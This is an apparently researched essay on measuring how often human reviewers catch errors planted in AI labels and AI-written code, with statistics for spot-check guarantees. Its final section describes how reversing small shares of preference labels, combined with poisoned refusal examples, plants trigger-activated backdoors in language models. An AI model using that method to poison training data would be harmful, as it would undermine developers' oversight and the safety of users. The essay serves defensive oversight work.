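When the mark was too harsh, teachers ended up 1.38 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given it and 1.58 points if they thought an AI had. The difference is 0.20 points, or 14% of the gap under a colleague's mark. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimate it at 0.30 points, or 22%. When the mark was too lenient, the gaps were 1.93 points for a colleague and 1.81 for an AI. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction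 of 0.63 points to an increase of 0.41, so an effect as large as the one for harsh marks remains possible.

These distances don't determine the catch rate, because different behavior can produce the same average. A teacher who left the harsh mark alone would be three points out, so an average gap of 1.5 could mean that half the teachers left the mark at 5 and half raised it to 8, a catch rate of 50%. It could also mean that every teacher raised the mark to 6.5, in which case they all rejected it but only partly corrected it. Some of the gap may also be deliberate, since teachers commented that they take illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances into account when grading.

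The checklist made the fair mark easy to work out, so the experiment measures reluctance to overrule a source separately from difficulty in spotting the error. Goulas and colleagues say that it therefore does not show how teachers would oversee an AI under real uncertainty, time pressure or fatigue. They attribute the effect largely to how able teachers thought the grader was, and these ratings statistically account for 73% of it. But they call this evidence suggestive, and they collected the ratings after the teachers had entered their marks. Teachers also rated colleagues as more able than algorithms in both conditions, so they cannot simply have believed that the AI was the better marker. The effect was largest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, although the intervals for some of these groups overlap with those for the teachers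 they were compared with.

An AI labeler in safety training can wrongly mark a harmless answer as unsafe or a dangerous one as acceptable. If the teachers' pattern carries over, reviewers may be more willing to let the first, stricter mistake stand when it comes from an AI. Nobody has tested this in safety labeling, but an organisation can easily do so by planting both kinds of error and comparing the catch rates.

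### Defects in AI-written code

In 2024 McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI used inserted bugs in their work on critic models, which *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes as models that help humans identify mistakes. Coding models have since changed a great deal, and now often write, run and correct a program before a person sees it.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied people overseeing an AI coding agent. Their 36 participants, who all knew at least basic Python, each completed six short programming tasks for which the agent wrote the code. Two tasks had correct code, two had code with a blatant defect that made the automatic checks fail, and two had code with a silent defect that passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions said that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants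 could read the code, run it on their own examples, edit it or question the agent.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), and the tasks differed enormously:

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merged classes that ran back to back | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Dropped people who attended more than one class | 3 of 12 |
| Report each machine's status | Kept the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 |
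| Order a waiting list | Kept a person's first listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treated upper and lower case as different when sorting | 6 of 12 |
| Total each member's bill | Ignored refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 |

The pilot sessions had not revealed this spread. Dissanayake and colleagues also traced where the checking failed. In six cases participants relied on the automatic checks alone. In 23 they also made a general check, such as rerunning the example provided or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 cases, and in the other five they did not see what the evidence meant. They fixed 26 of the 30 defects they recognised this way, and two more defects by other routes.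 A reviewer of labels only has to reject a wrong label, not repair it, so the closer equivalent of the catch rate is the share of defects that participants recognised, which is at least 30 of 71 (42%).

People who missed a defect usually didn't realize it. In 34 of the 43 cases where a silent defect survived, the participant rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when participants had fixed the defect. Reviewers' confidence is therefore a poor substitute for planted errors. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a little more useful, but mainly when Dissanayake and colleagues compared each rating with the same person's other ratings.

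Participants also fixed a larger share of silent defects after seeing how their solutions to the first three tasks had fared, 18 of 35 compared with 10 of 36 before. They did not check more often in the second half, but their checks were better targeted. One participant said an unexpected failure had suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". Practice may account for part of the rise. A visible failure seemed to sharpen attention only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people, and the researchers treat the result as suggestive.

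In this study, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The tasks were short, nothing depended on the code, and one participant said the low stakes made more effort seem unnecessary.

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), 86 programmers did a task closer to accepting or rejecting a label. An assertion is a line of code that states a condition and raises an error if the condition fails. Each participant saw ten short Python functions, each with an assertion about what the function should return, and judged whether the assertion was right. Half the assertions were wrong. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 had written all the assertions in earlier research,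 so none of the errors were planted. The experimenters picked functions for which the models had produced both a correct and an incorrect assertion.

Participants rejected 49.0% of the wrong assertions, about the rate expected from tossing a coin, and 26.1% of the correct ones. At these rates, reviewers checking the organisation's 299 sampled labels, three of which were corrupted, would reject one or two corrupted labels and about 77 correct ones. Someone would then have to separate the corrupted labels from the correct ones.

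Results differed widely between functions. One function returns the distinct elements that two lists share. Its wrong assertion kept duplicates, so it would have raised an error on some correct results, but only 10% of the people who saw it rejected it. For a function about matching brackets, 82% rejected the wrong assertion, but 82% of those who saw the correct assertion also rejected it.

As in the study of the coding agent, participants' confidence was uninformative, averaging about 4 out of 5 whether the assertion was right or wrong and whether or not they had judged it correctly. Review time was more informative. Participants took 123 seconds on average when they caught a wrong assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one, and those overseeing the coding agent spent 10.8 minutes on silent defects they fixed and 5.8 on those they missed. People who find an error may naturally spend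 longer on it, so this does not prove that slower reviewing would help. Beck and colleagues found no such difference in time, as their participants spent about 55 seconds on a screen whether they judged it correctly or not.

Some assertions came with a comment describing what they tested, but even accurate comments did not improve people's judgments. Comments that left out part of the condition made people less accurate than accurate comments did, and more confident than they were with no comment. An AI labeler's rationale may also fail to raise the catch rate. Organisations can test this by showing some planted errors with a rationale and others without.

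### Wrong advice to doctors

Medical experiments have compared how well people do with right and wrong advice. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

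Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of the mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For moderately experienced radiologists the share fell from 81.3% to 24.8%, and for very experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%. The percentages for wrong suggestions are minimum catch rates, because a radiologist who rejected the suggestion but chose another wrong category still counted as wrong. Experience reduced the loss of accuracy here, as skill did with the coding agent, but Kaufman and Murali found no sign that programming experience predicted accuracy.

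Neither the radiologists' results nor the emissions experiment shows how people would have done without a suggestion. Another 2026 review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that in a simulated study of 223 health professionals, correct AI advice made an accurate decision far more likely, but wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline. People would therefore probably have avoided some of the errors they let through if they had seen no suggestion.

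*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that when the model gave a biased answer, physicians' second attempts often stayed the same or got worse. Showing physicians the model's reasoning before a third attempt did not reduce the effect. The estimated odds ratio for the second attempt was 46, with a 95% interval from 6 to 5,868, so the direction of the effect is clear but its size is very uncertain.

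In *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026), general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (details the model had made up) in 6.5% of responses from AMIE, a medical model. The paper says that cardiologists overseeing the model usually identify these hallucinations. But the researchers did not plant the errors, so the 6.5% includes only responses in which the cardiologists noticed a hallucination, and the share of all hallucinations they caught is unknown.

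### Agreement with the AI

A much larger group of studies measures how far people move towards an AI's suggestions, which is different from how often they miss its errors. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 crowd workers to assign themes such as "vaccine hesitancy" to quotes from community conversations in New York and Boston. Some worked unaided, and others saw themes suggested by a language model, either as text or already highlighted. Five people labelled each quote in each condition, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. The workers with suggestions followed them strongly, which changed the overall distribution of labels, and most of the groups with suggestions felt more confident. They were no faster, although they may have spent part of their extra time answering a question about how useful the suggestions were.

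This design has the unaided baseline that Beck and colleagues lacked, but it has no AI suggestions known to be wrong. Even without AI, people agreed only poorly to moderately on which themes applied, so a quote often had several reasonable answers. A worker who switched to the model's theme may have been misled, noticed something they had missed, or swapped one defensible answer for another. To count the switch as a miss, somebody would have to prove the suggested theme wrong, as the panel of five experts does for a planted error.

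Schroeder and colleagues found that the model scored significantly better when graded against labels people had made with its help than against labels made without it. This supports hiding the AI labels from the experts who certify planted errors and control items. The study also included questions with near-unanimous answers to test whether workers understood the task. Workers failed 11.6% of these, and the failure rate did not differ significantly between those who had AI suggestions and those who did not. Easy gold items can identify people who are not following the task, but people can pass them and still rely heavily on the AI.

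### Why the rates do not transfer

An organisation that has no time to plant errors may want to borrow a published catch rate. Four of the studies report something close to one:

| Study | People and task | Wrong items among those each person saw | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | Online workers checking emissions figures | 40% or 70% | 31% to 82%, by kind of error |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Programmers overseeing a coding agent | 67%, half of them silent | 39% of silent defects (8% to 75%, by task) |
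| Kaufman and Murali | Programmers judging assertions | 50% | 49% (10% and 82% on two functions) |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Radiologists rating mammograms | 24% | At least 20% to 46%, by experience |

The averages in the last column depend on which errors the researchers happened to include, so they are not rough estimates of one human ability. If Beck and colleagues had used only rule errors, their participants would have looked worse than the programmers judging assertions. If every silent defect had been like the ignored refunds, the people overseeing the coding agent would have looked much better. The definition of a catch also varies across the studies: marking a figure incorrect, repairing a program, or choosing the right category from several.

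In these studies, about a quarter or more of the items each participant saw were wrong, whereas a reviewer spot-checking labels with 1% corrupted might see one wrong label in a hundred. Most participants checked ten items or fewer. None judged preference labels, where the wrong answer can be fluent, mostly accurate and slightly worse than the other answer.

In several of the tasks, people did best when they could compare the AI's output with something on the screen, such as a digit in a table. Kaufman and Murali asked ten more programmers to think aloud, and they were more accurate on assertions that they could match clause by clause with the function's description. People did worse when they had to apply a rule or think of a case that nobody had shown them, such as two classes that meet exactly at the hour. For preference labels, this suggests that reviewers will catch a label that rewards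 a wrong date more often than one that rewards a missing warning. That is a reason to plant many omissions and measure how often reviewers catch them, rather than assume a rate.

A catch rate that an organisation measures itself can also go out of date. If the organisation replaces its AI labeler with a newer model, it should plant new errors even when the reviewers and guidelines stay the same, because the new model will make different mistakes.

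## Estimating a catch rate from a limited number of planted errors

When reviewers reject 80 of the organisation's 100 planted errors, the best estimate of the catch rate is 80%, but another 100 errors of the same sort might have produced 74 rejections or 86. Each planted error is like a toss of a weighted coin that comes up "reject" with probability s, and the organisation has to estimate s from a limited number of tosses. The calculation treats every rejection as a genuine catch, although reviewers may have recognised some planted errors as tests.

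### The margin on a single rate

The exact method of Clopper and Pearson gives a 95% interval for s of 70.8% to 87.3%, the lowest and highest values that fit the result. If s were 70.8%, reviewers would catch 80 or more of 100 errors only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 87.3%, they would catch 80 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Only the low end matters for a detection guarantee, so an organisation can put the whole 5% risk of error there and claim with 95% confidence that reviewers catch at least 72% of errors.

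Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many planted errors. The hours in this table assume that five experts certify each error and one reviewer judges it, at three minutes per person:

| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval for s | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 59% to 93% | 7.5 |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% | 30 |
| 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% | 120 |
| 1,600 | 1,280 | 78% to 82% | 480 |

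The organisation can estimate how many errors to plant with the approximation n = 3.84 × s × (1 − s) / h², where h is the margin it will tolerate on either side. For a margin of five points, it needs 246 planted errors if s is about 80%, and 385 if s is about 50%, the rate that requires the most. Since nobody knows s beforehand, 385 is the safe number unless a small pilot suggests a higher rate.

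The approximation fails when reviewers catch every planted error, because it then gives a margin of zero. If they miss none of m planted errors, the same arithmetic as for the sample of 299 labels gives 95% confidence that their true miss rate is at most about 3/m, which statisticians call the rule of three. This upper limit is about 3% for 100 planted errors and about 14% for 20 (the rule gives 15%, because it is slightly too cautious for small numbers).

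The false rejection rate, estimated from correctly labeled control items, also needs a confidence interval. If reviewers reject 5 of 100 correct labels, the 95% confidence interval is 1.6% to 11.3%.

### Few reviewers, many judgments

The interval of 71% to 87% assumes that the 100 judgments are independent. Suppose instead that five reviewers judged 20 planted errors each. A careful reviewer will catch nearly all of theirs and a hasty one will miss many, so the twentieth judgment by the same person adds less than the first judgment by somebody new. The within-reviewer correlation, ρ, measures how much more alike two judgments by one person are than two by different people. With m judgments per reviewer, the variance of the estimated catch rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

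1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

With m = 20 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 2.9. The 100 judgments therefore give about as much information as 34 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 63% to 92%. A correlation of 0.1 means that reviewers differ substantially, with true catch rates of something like 95%, 90%, 80%, 75% and 60% across the team.

Planting more errors for the same five people helps very little. With 100 errors each, their 500 judgments would count as 46 independent ones, and that number can never exceed 5/0.1, or 50. Twenty reviewers with five planted errors each would make only 100 judgments, but these would count as 71 independent ones.

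The correction applies in full if the organisation wants the catch rate of a larger pool that the five reviewers represent, or of whoever will do the job next month. If it wants the catch rate of these five people, and they check all the sampled labels in equal shares, the differences between them are part of what it is measuring, and the interval for 100 independent trials is about right.

Judgments can also cluster by item. If all five reviewers see the same 20 planted errors, one subtle error can produce five misses, and the test covers only 20 errors no matter how many people take it. Giving each reviewer different errors avoids this. Forensic "black-box" studies, in which examiners judge evidence whose true source the experimenters know, have the same problem. According to *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies* (2019), these studies often contain comparisons that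 are not independent, but analysts use methods that assume they are.

### Scores for individual reviewers

The same 100 judgments include only 20 per reviewer, which is too few to rank the five reviewers reliably. A reviewer who caught 12 of 20 errors has an interval of 36% to 81%, and one who caught 19 of 20 has an interval of 75% to nearly 100%, so even a gap this large could be partly luck.

Airports have far more data per person. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) compared each screener's hit rate on projected weapons on even days with their rate on odd days. The two rates should correlate strongly if they measure a stable skill. For 333 cabin-baggage screeners, the correlation was 0.19 with one month of data and only 0.33 with seven. Correlations between successive periods reached at most 0.58, which Hofer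 and Schwaninger also considered too low for judging individuals. For 74 hold-baggage screeners, the even-odd correlation was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six.

They offered two explanations. The cabin images were so easy that almost everyone scored near the maximum, which left little difference between screeners to measure. The cabin software also placed each weapon at a random position in a random passenger's bag, so some screeners happened to get harder images. Hold-baggage screeners saw complete stored images in which the bag and the position of the bomb never changed.

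Buser and colleagues later worked out how many projected images are needed for a reliable cabin score. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. The textbook minimum is 0.7 for a first indication and 0.8, ideally above 0.9, for decisions with consequences for the person. In the first half-year they studied, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7 and 357 gave 0.9. By the eighth half-year, screeners had improved or grown familiar with the images, and their scores were closer together. A reliability of 0.7 then took 189 images, and 0.9 took 728, more than any screener saw in that half-year.

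Reliability increased with test length as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. For the first half-year, the formula gives a reliability of about 0.33 for 20 images and implies a within-screener correlation of about 0.02. With that correlation, the design effect for five reviewers with 20 errors each would be only 1.5. The 0.1 used above is therefore pessimistic for people as uniform as trained and certified screeners, but label reviewers may vary more, as the programmers overseeing the coding agent did. Larger differences between reviewers make individual scores more reliable but the estimate for the wider pool less precise.

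Crowd platforms often use fewer known items. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should equal the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. If five reviewers split 299 sampled labels, each checks about 60 and needs eight gold questions. The rule comes from work on combining many people's numerical estimates, such as guesses at a product's price, where a rough idea of each person's quality is enough. If a reviewer catches six of eight planted errors, the interval for their catch rate is 35% to 97%.

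### Weighting by kind of error

If reviewers catch different kinds of error at different rates, the catch rate for the labeler's real mistakes is the weighted sum

s = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + … ,

where each w is the share of real mistakes that belong to one kind and each s is the catch rate for that kind. Take the four rates from the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, 82%, 77%, 77% and 31%. With equal shares the weighted rate is about 0.67. If 80% of the real mistakes are of the hardest kind and the other three kinds split the remaining 20% equally, it is about 0.41.

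The weights also determine how many errors of each kind to plant. With 25 of each, the estimate of 41% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, because it depends mostly on the 25 trials with the hardest kind. If the organisation plants 80 of the hardest kind and six or seven of each of the others, the margin falls to about nine points.

The shares are also estimates. Suppose experts have confirmed 30 real mistakes by the AI labeler, and 24 are of the hardest kind. That is 80%, but the true share could be between 61% and 92%. Over that range, the weighted catch rate falls from 49% to 35%, even if the four rates are exact. Finding more real mistakes may then be a better use of expert time than certifying more planted ones.

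A claim about sabotage depends on the lowest catch rate for any kind of error, not the weighted average, so each kind needs enough planted errors. Eight catches out of 25 give a confidence interval of 15% to 54%. The lowest measured rate also tends to be somewhat too low, because chance partly determines which kind has the lowest rate. This bias makes a guarantee based on that rate more cautious.

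### Skill and readiness to reject

Two reviewers who are equally able to tell right labels from wrong ones can have different catch rates, because one rejects labels on weaker evidence. Signal detection theory separates this willingness to reject from the ability to tell labels apart. It assumes that each label gives the reviewer some evidence that it is wrong, and that the reviewer rejects the label when the evidence passes a threshold. Wrong labels give more evidence on average, but the ranges for right and wrong labels overlap, so every threshold produces some misses and some false rejections. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied the theory to people who look for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs.

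The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the averages for wrong and correct labels, in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, which in the terms used here are

d′ = z(s) − z(r) and c = −½ × (z(s) + z(r)),

where s is the catch rate, r is the false rejection rate, and z turns a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A positive c means reluctance to reject.

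Suppose one reviewer rejects 80% of planted errors and 10% of control items, and another rejects 90% and 20%. The second has the better catch rate, but d′ is 2.12 for both. They differ only in c, which is +0.22 for the first and −0.22 for the second. A reviewer with this sensitivity could reach any catch rate by moving the threshold, at a growing cost in correct labels. The last column assumes a sample of 299 labels with three wrong ones:

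| Catch rate | False rejection rate | Correct labels rejected, out of 296 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 30 |
| 90% | 20% | 59 |
| 95% | 32% | 94 |
| 99% | 58% | 172 |

Kaufman and Murali's programmers rejected 49.0% of wrong assertions and 26.1% of correct ones. This gives a d′ of about 0.62, which means they could tell wrong assertions from correct ones, but only weakly. Their c of +0.33 means they leaned towards accepting assertions.

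Separating threshold from sensitivity helps an organisation choose a remedy when the catch rate is too low. If reviewers' threshold for rejecting a label is too high, the organisation can tell them to reject when in doubt and pay experts to sort out the extra false rejections. If sensitivity is low, that instruction mostly adds false rejections, and the remedy is to improve the training or the task. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists poorly designed interfaces and too little viewing time among the reasons people miss relevant cues.

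Hofer and Schwaninger made the same objection to hit rates at airports. Some cabin screeners never raised an alarm when the software had projected nothing, while one did so for 19% of bags. A few of those alarms may have been for real prohibited items, but the spread suggests that hit rates differ partly because some screeners are more cautious than others. Buser and colleagues had no usable false-alarm data either, because many cabin alarms concern ordinary rule-breaking such as large bottles of liquid.

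Separating d′ from c also helps in testing the format of a review. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes two ways in which a long record of an AI's working could affect whoever checks the result. A convincing record could make errors harder to see, which lowers d′, or the number of steps could make the checker more doubtful, which lowers c and raises false rejections. The overseers in that study were language models. An organisation testing how the labeler's rationales affect human reviewers needs control items as well as planted errors to tell the two effects apart.

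Published values of d′ need careful interpretation because researchers define hits and false alarms differently. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm, and includes only cases in which the person initially disagreed with the AI. Its d′ therefore does not measure the sensitivity of a reviewer who sees the label from the start.

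On a small test, a reviewer may catch 20 of 20 planted errors and reject none of 20 control items, which makes d′ infinite by the formula. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses the usual correction, which adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total, so 20 of 20 becomes 20.5/21. The reviewer's d′ is then 3.96. A reviewer with perfect scores on 100 of each would get 5.16, but the extra 1.2 comes only from the longer test.

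### Counting "unsure" answers

Many reviews let people answer "unsure", and the measured catch rate can depend more on how the organisation counts those answers than on the reviewers. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports a large example from a crime laboratory. Between December 2015 and June 2021, the Houston Forensic Science Center added 51 mock cases to its firearms examiners' ordinary work. Staff fired the bullets and cartridge cases themselves and marked many of them with ultraviolet ink so they could later tell which gun each had come from. The examiners, who did not know which cases were mock, compared pairs of items under a microscope and reported "identification" (same gun), "elimination" (different guns) or "inconclusive".

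| Truth | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun (386 comparisons) | 267 | 119 | 0 |
| Different guns (143 comparisons) | 0 | 106 | 37 |

The examiners never gave a wrong definite answer, and the laboratory rated every result satisfactory because it does not treat "inconclusive" as an error. Neuman and colleagues report that 40.3% of comparisons with a definite true answer came back inconclusive. Their denominator of 558 includes 29 items that were truly unsuitable for comparison, and without these the share is 42.5%. The overall share also depends on the mix of cases. Examiners called 31% of the same-gun pairs inconclusive but 74% of the different-gun pairs, so they recognised a different gun in only 26% of the comparisons where there was one. The laboratory had deliberately included difficult items, and two examiners had to agree on each conclusion, so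 the figures do not describe one examiner's routine work.

Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, found that researchers had proposed nearly every possible treatment of inconclusive answers: ignoring them, counting them all as correct, counting them all as errors, or judging each by the quality of the evidence. They point out that a method that always answers "inconclusive" is useless, yet has the same error rates of zero as a method that is always right. They recommend publishing the whole table of answers for each true state, as above, because readers can't reconstruct it from a pair of error rates.

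The choice of denominator has caused disputes even where errors were few. In a handwriting study by Hicklin and colleagues, examiners wrongly attributed samples by different writers to one person in 114 of 3,713 decisions, or 3.1%. *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* (Kukucka, 2022) argues that inconclusive decisions should be left out of the denominator, which raises the rate to 3.6%. *Reply to Kukucka* (Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues, 2022) says the study counted those decisions as neither errors nor correct, and also reported the rate without them.

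The catch rate can depend heavily on how the organisation counts "unsure" answers. Suppose reviewers reject 60 of 100 planted errors, accept 15 and mark 25 as unsure. The catch rate is 60% if "unsure" counts as a miss, 80% if the organisation leaves those items out, and 85% if it counts them as caught. The right choice depends on what happens to unsure labels in the real spot-check. If nobody looks at them again, they are misses. If they go to an expert who would reject 90% of such labels, the catch rate is 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.90, or 82.5%. To measure the expert's rate, the organisation can send the 25 unsure planted errors through the same process, unmarked and mixed with control items that reviewers were also unsure about. It also has to apply the same rule to control items, because a system that sends every doubtful label to an expert may send many correct ones.

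Leaving out the unsure items is the hardest option to defend. Albright (2022), in *How to make better forensic decisions*, uses signal detection theory to explain why. An examiner who can give a third answer, "inconclusive", has two thresholds and gives that answer for everything between them. Moving the thresholds apart removes more of the difficult cases and makes the examiner look more accurate. In his model, the error rate more than doubles when those cases are included.

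Albright would have examiners always choose between the two definite answers and rate their confidence on an eight-point scale. Each point on the scale can then serve as a threshold, so one test shows how the catch rate and false rejection rate change together. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) uses a similar scale for people who check face-recognition matches, from −3 (certain that the photographs show different people) to 3 (certain that they show the same person), and calculates d′ and c at six thresholds. For label review, the forced choice is useful even without the confidence ratings because it leaves no unscored items. The ratings may help less, because Albright's case for them draws on eyewitness research in which confidence predicted accuracy, whereas Kaufman and Murali's programmers were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

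Reviewers can also skip hard items. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) found that only two forensic black-box studies had released enough information to calculate how many items participants left unanswered for both kinds of error, and that the studies do not adjust for the missing answers. If people skip the items they find hardest, their remaining answers overstate their accuracy. A cautious organisation counts a skipped planted error as a miss.

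### Mills's estimate of the errors that remain

Mills planted faults in programs to find out how many of the original faults his testers had left behind. If they find a certain share of the planted faults, the method assumes that they have found the same share of the real ones:

total real errors ≈ real errors found × planted errors / planted errors found.

Suppose reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors in a batch of labels and reject 40 other labels that experts confirm as wrong. Excluding the planted errors, the batch had an estimated 40 × 100/80 = 50 wrong labels, of which 10 remain. Uncertainty in the catch rate alone gives a range of about 6 to 16 for the number remaining.

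The estimate is too low if real errors are harder to catch than planted ones. If reviewers caught 55% of the real errors, the batch would have held about 73 wrong labels and 33 would remain. The estimate is also zero whenever reviewers find no real errors, even if they caught only a fifth of the planted ones. Expert confirmation is essential because every false rejection counted as a real error inflates the estimated total.

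### Two independent reviewers

Capture–recapture, which ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, needs no planted errors. Two reviewers check the same labels separately. Suppose the first finds 40 wrong labels, the second finds 35, and 28 are on both lists. The first reviewer caught 28 of the second's 35, which suggests a catch rate of 80%, and the second caught 28 of the first's 40, which suggests 70%. The estimated total is 40 × 35/28, or 50. Together they found 47, so they both missed about three.

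This formula works only if every wrong label is equally easy to catch and the reviewers miss labels independently. Suppose a batch contains 100 wrong labels. Each reviewer catches 90% of 50 of them, but the other 50 reward answers with a subtle omission that neither reviewer notices. Each reviewer finds about 45 wrong labels, and about 40 or 41 of these are found by both. The formula then gives a total of 50 wrong labels and a catch rate of 90%, when the true rate is 45%. Two people with the same training and guidelines are likely to miss the same kinds of errors. A planted set that includes omissions would reveal this problem, because the organisation knows where the planted errors are.

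Independence also means that the second reviewer must not see the first one's decisions. In Houston, a second examiner verified every comparison but could usually see the first examiner's conclusion. The laboratory hid the conclusion in about one case a month. The high agreement between its examiners is therefore weak evidence of how often two people working separately would agree.

Two reviewers can also agree in rejecting a correct label. In the emissions experiment, 79% of participants rejected the correct BlackBerry figure, so two people chosen at random would both have rejected it about 62% of the time. An expert panel still has to confirm the errors that both reviewers report. The method also needs many real errors. If 1% of labels are wrong, a sample of 299 contains about three errors, far too few to estimate the overlap between reviewers' finds.

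### Defects that surface after review

The remaining option is to wait and see which errors reviewers missed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies randomly sample their AI-generated code and analyses, and record what kind of human review each item had and whether any defects were found during review, after review, or after the work went into use. If reviewers found 40 defects and another 10 surfaced later, their catch rate appears to be 80%. These are natural errors in real work, so the estimate doesn't depend on planted errors looking realistic.

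But 80% is an upper limit. If 30 more defects are never found, reviewers caught 40 of 80, or half. Chan and colleagues point out that the count depends on later testing and monitoring, which may not detect all errors equally well. They add that people may disagree about what a defect in a scientific paper is, or discover it only long after publication. They rate this method the most laborious of the oversight measures they recommend to companies.

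This approach works less well for labels than for code. A faulty program may crash or give a visibly wrong result, and a programmer can trace the failure to the line that caused it. A wrong preference label is one of thousands that each shift a model's behaviour slightly, and nobody reads it again. An organisation can instead take a second random sample of labels that reviewers have already accepted and have the expert panel judge them from scratch. Each clear error the panel finds is a confirmed miss, and the next planted set should include errors of that kind.

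## Discounting what a spot-check can guarantee

When 1% of labels are corrupted, a sample of 299 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them only if reviewers reject every wrong label they see. At the organisation's estimated catch rate of 80%, the chance falls to 91%. At 31%, the rate Beck and colleagues measured for errors that people could recognise only by applying accounting rules, it falls to 60%.

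### The corrected formula

Two things have to happen before a spot-check catches a corrupted label. The random draw has to pick one, which happens with probability f, and the reviewer has to reject it, which happens with probability s. Each draw therefore produces a catch with probability f × s. The chance that n draws produce no catch is (1 − f × s) multiplied by itself n times, so the detection guarantee is

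1 − (1 − f × s)^n.

With s = 1, this is the usual formula. For a 95% guarantee, n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f × s), which is about 3 / (f × s), or the old sample size divided by s. The table assumes a corrupted share of 1%, except in the last column:

| Catch rate s | Chance that 299 labels produce a catch | Labels needed for 95% | Smallest corrupted share that 299 labels detect with 95% probability |
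|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 299 | 1.0% |
| 80% | 91% | 373 | 1.2% |
| 71% | 88% | 421 | 1.4% |
| 50% | 78% | 598 | 2.0% |
| 31% | 60% | 965 | 3.2% |

At three minutes per label, restoring the guarantee takes about 19 hours of reviewing instead of 15 if s is 80%, and 48 hours if s is 31%. An organisation that can't spare the extra hours can keep its 299 labels and make a weaker claim. With a catch rate of 31%, it can say that it would probably notice corruption of 3.2%, but not of 1%.

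### How small a corrupted share matters

The required sample also depends on what share of corrupted labels the organisation needs to notice. One reason to worry about a share of 1% is the backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a request contains a certain phrase, the trigger. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, measured how many reversed preference labels it takes to create a backdoor. They added a trigger phrase to some of the requests in a public preference dataset and reversed the labels for those requests, so that the harmful answer counted as the better one. They then trained models on this data and counted how often the models complied with harmful requests that contained the trigger.

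With direct preference optimisation, reversing 2% of the preference pairs was enough to make a small model comply every time. Smaller shares did not achieve this on their own. But when Sanderson and colleagues had also poisoned 0.5% of the refusal examples in an earlier training stage, about 22 of 4,500, reversing 1% or less of the preference pairs brought the success rate close to 100%. When the preference pairs were clean, training on them almost completely removed the effect of those 22 examples. A developer who tested each stage separately would have set the tolerable share of poisoned data too high.

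Other methods are less fragile. When Sanderson and colleagues first trained a reward model on the labels, reversing 5% of the pairs had no meaningful effect unless they had also poisoned the earlier stage. But *SAFER* (2025) cites 2024 experiments in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data planted a backdoor, and others in which reversing 0.3% of the labels, selected by an algorithm, was enough to manipulate a model. These attackers could usually edit the requests as well as the labels. An attacker who controls only the AI labeler would need a trigger that already occurs in the requests, such as a topic or a product name.

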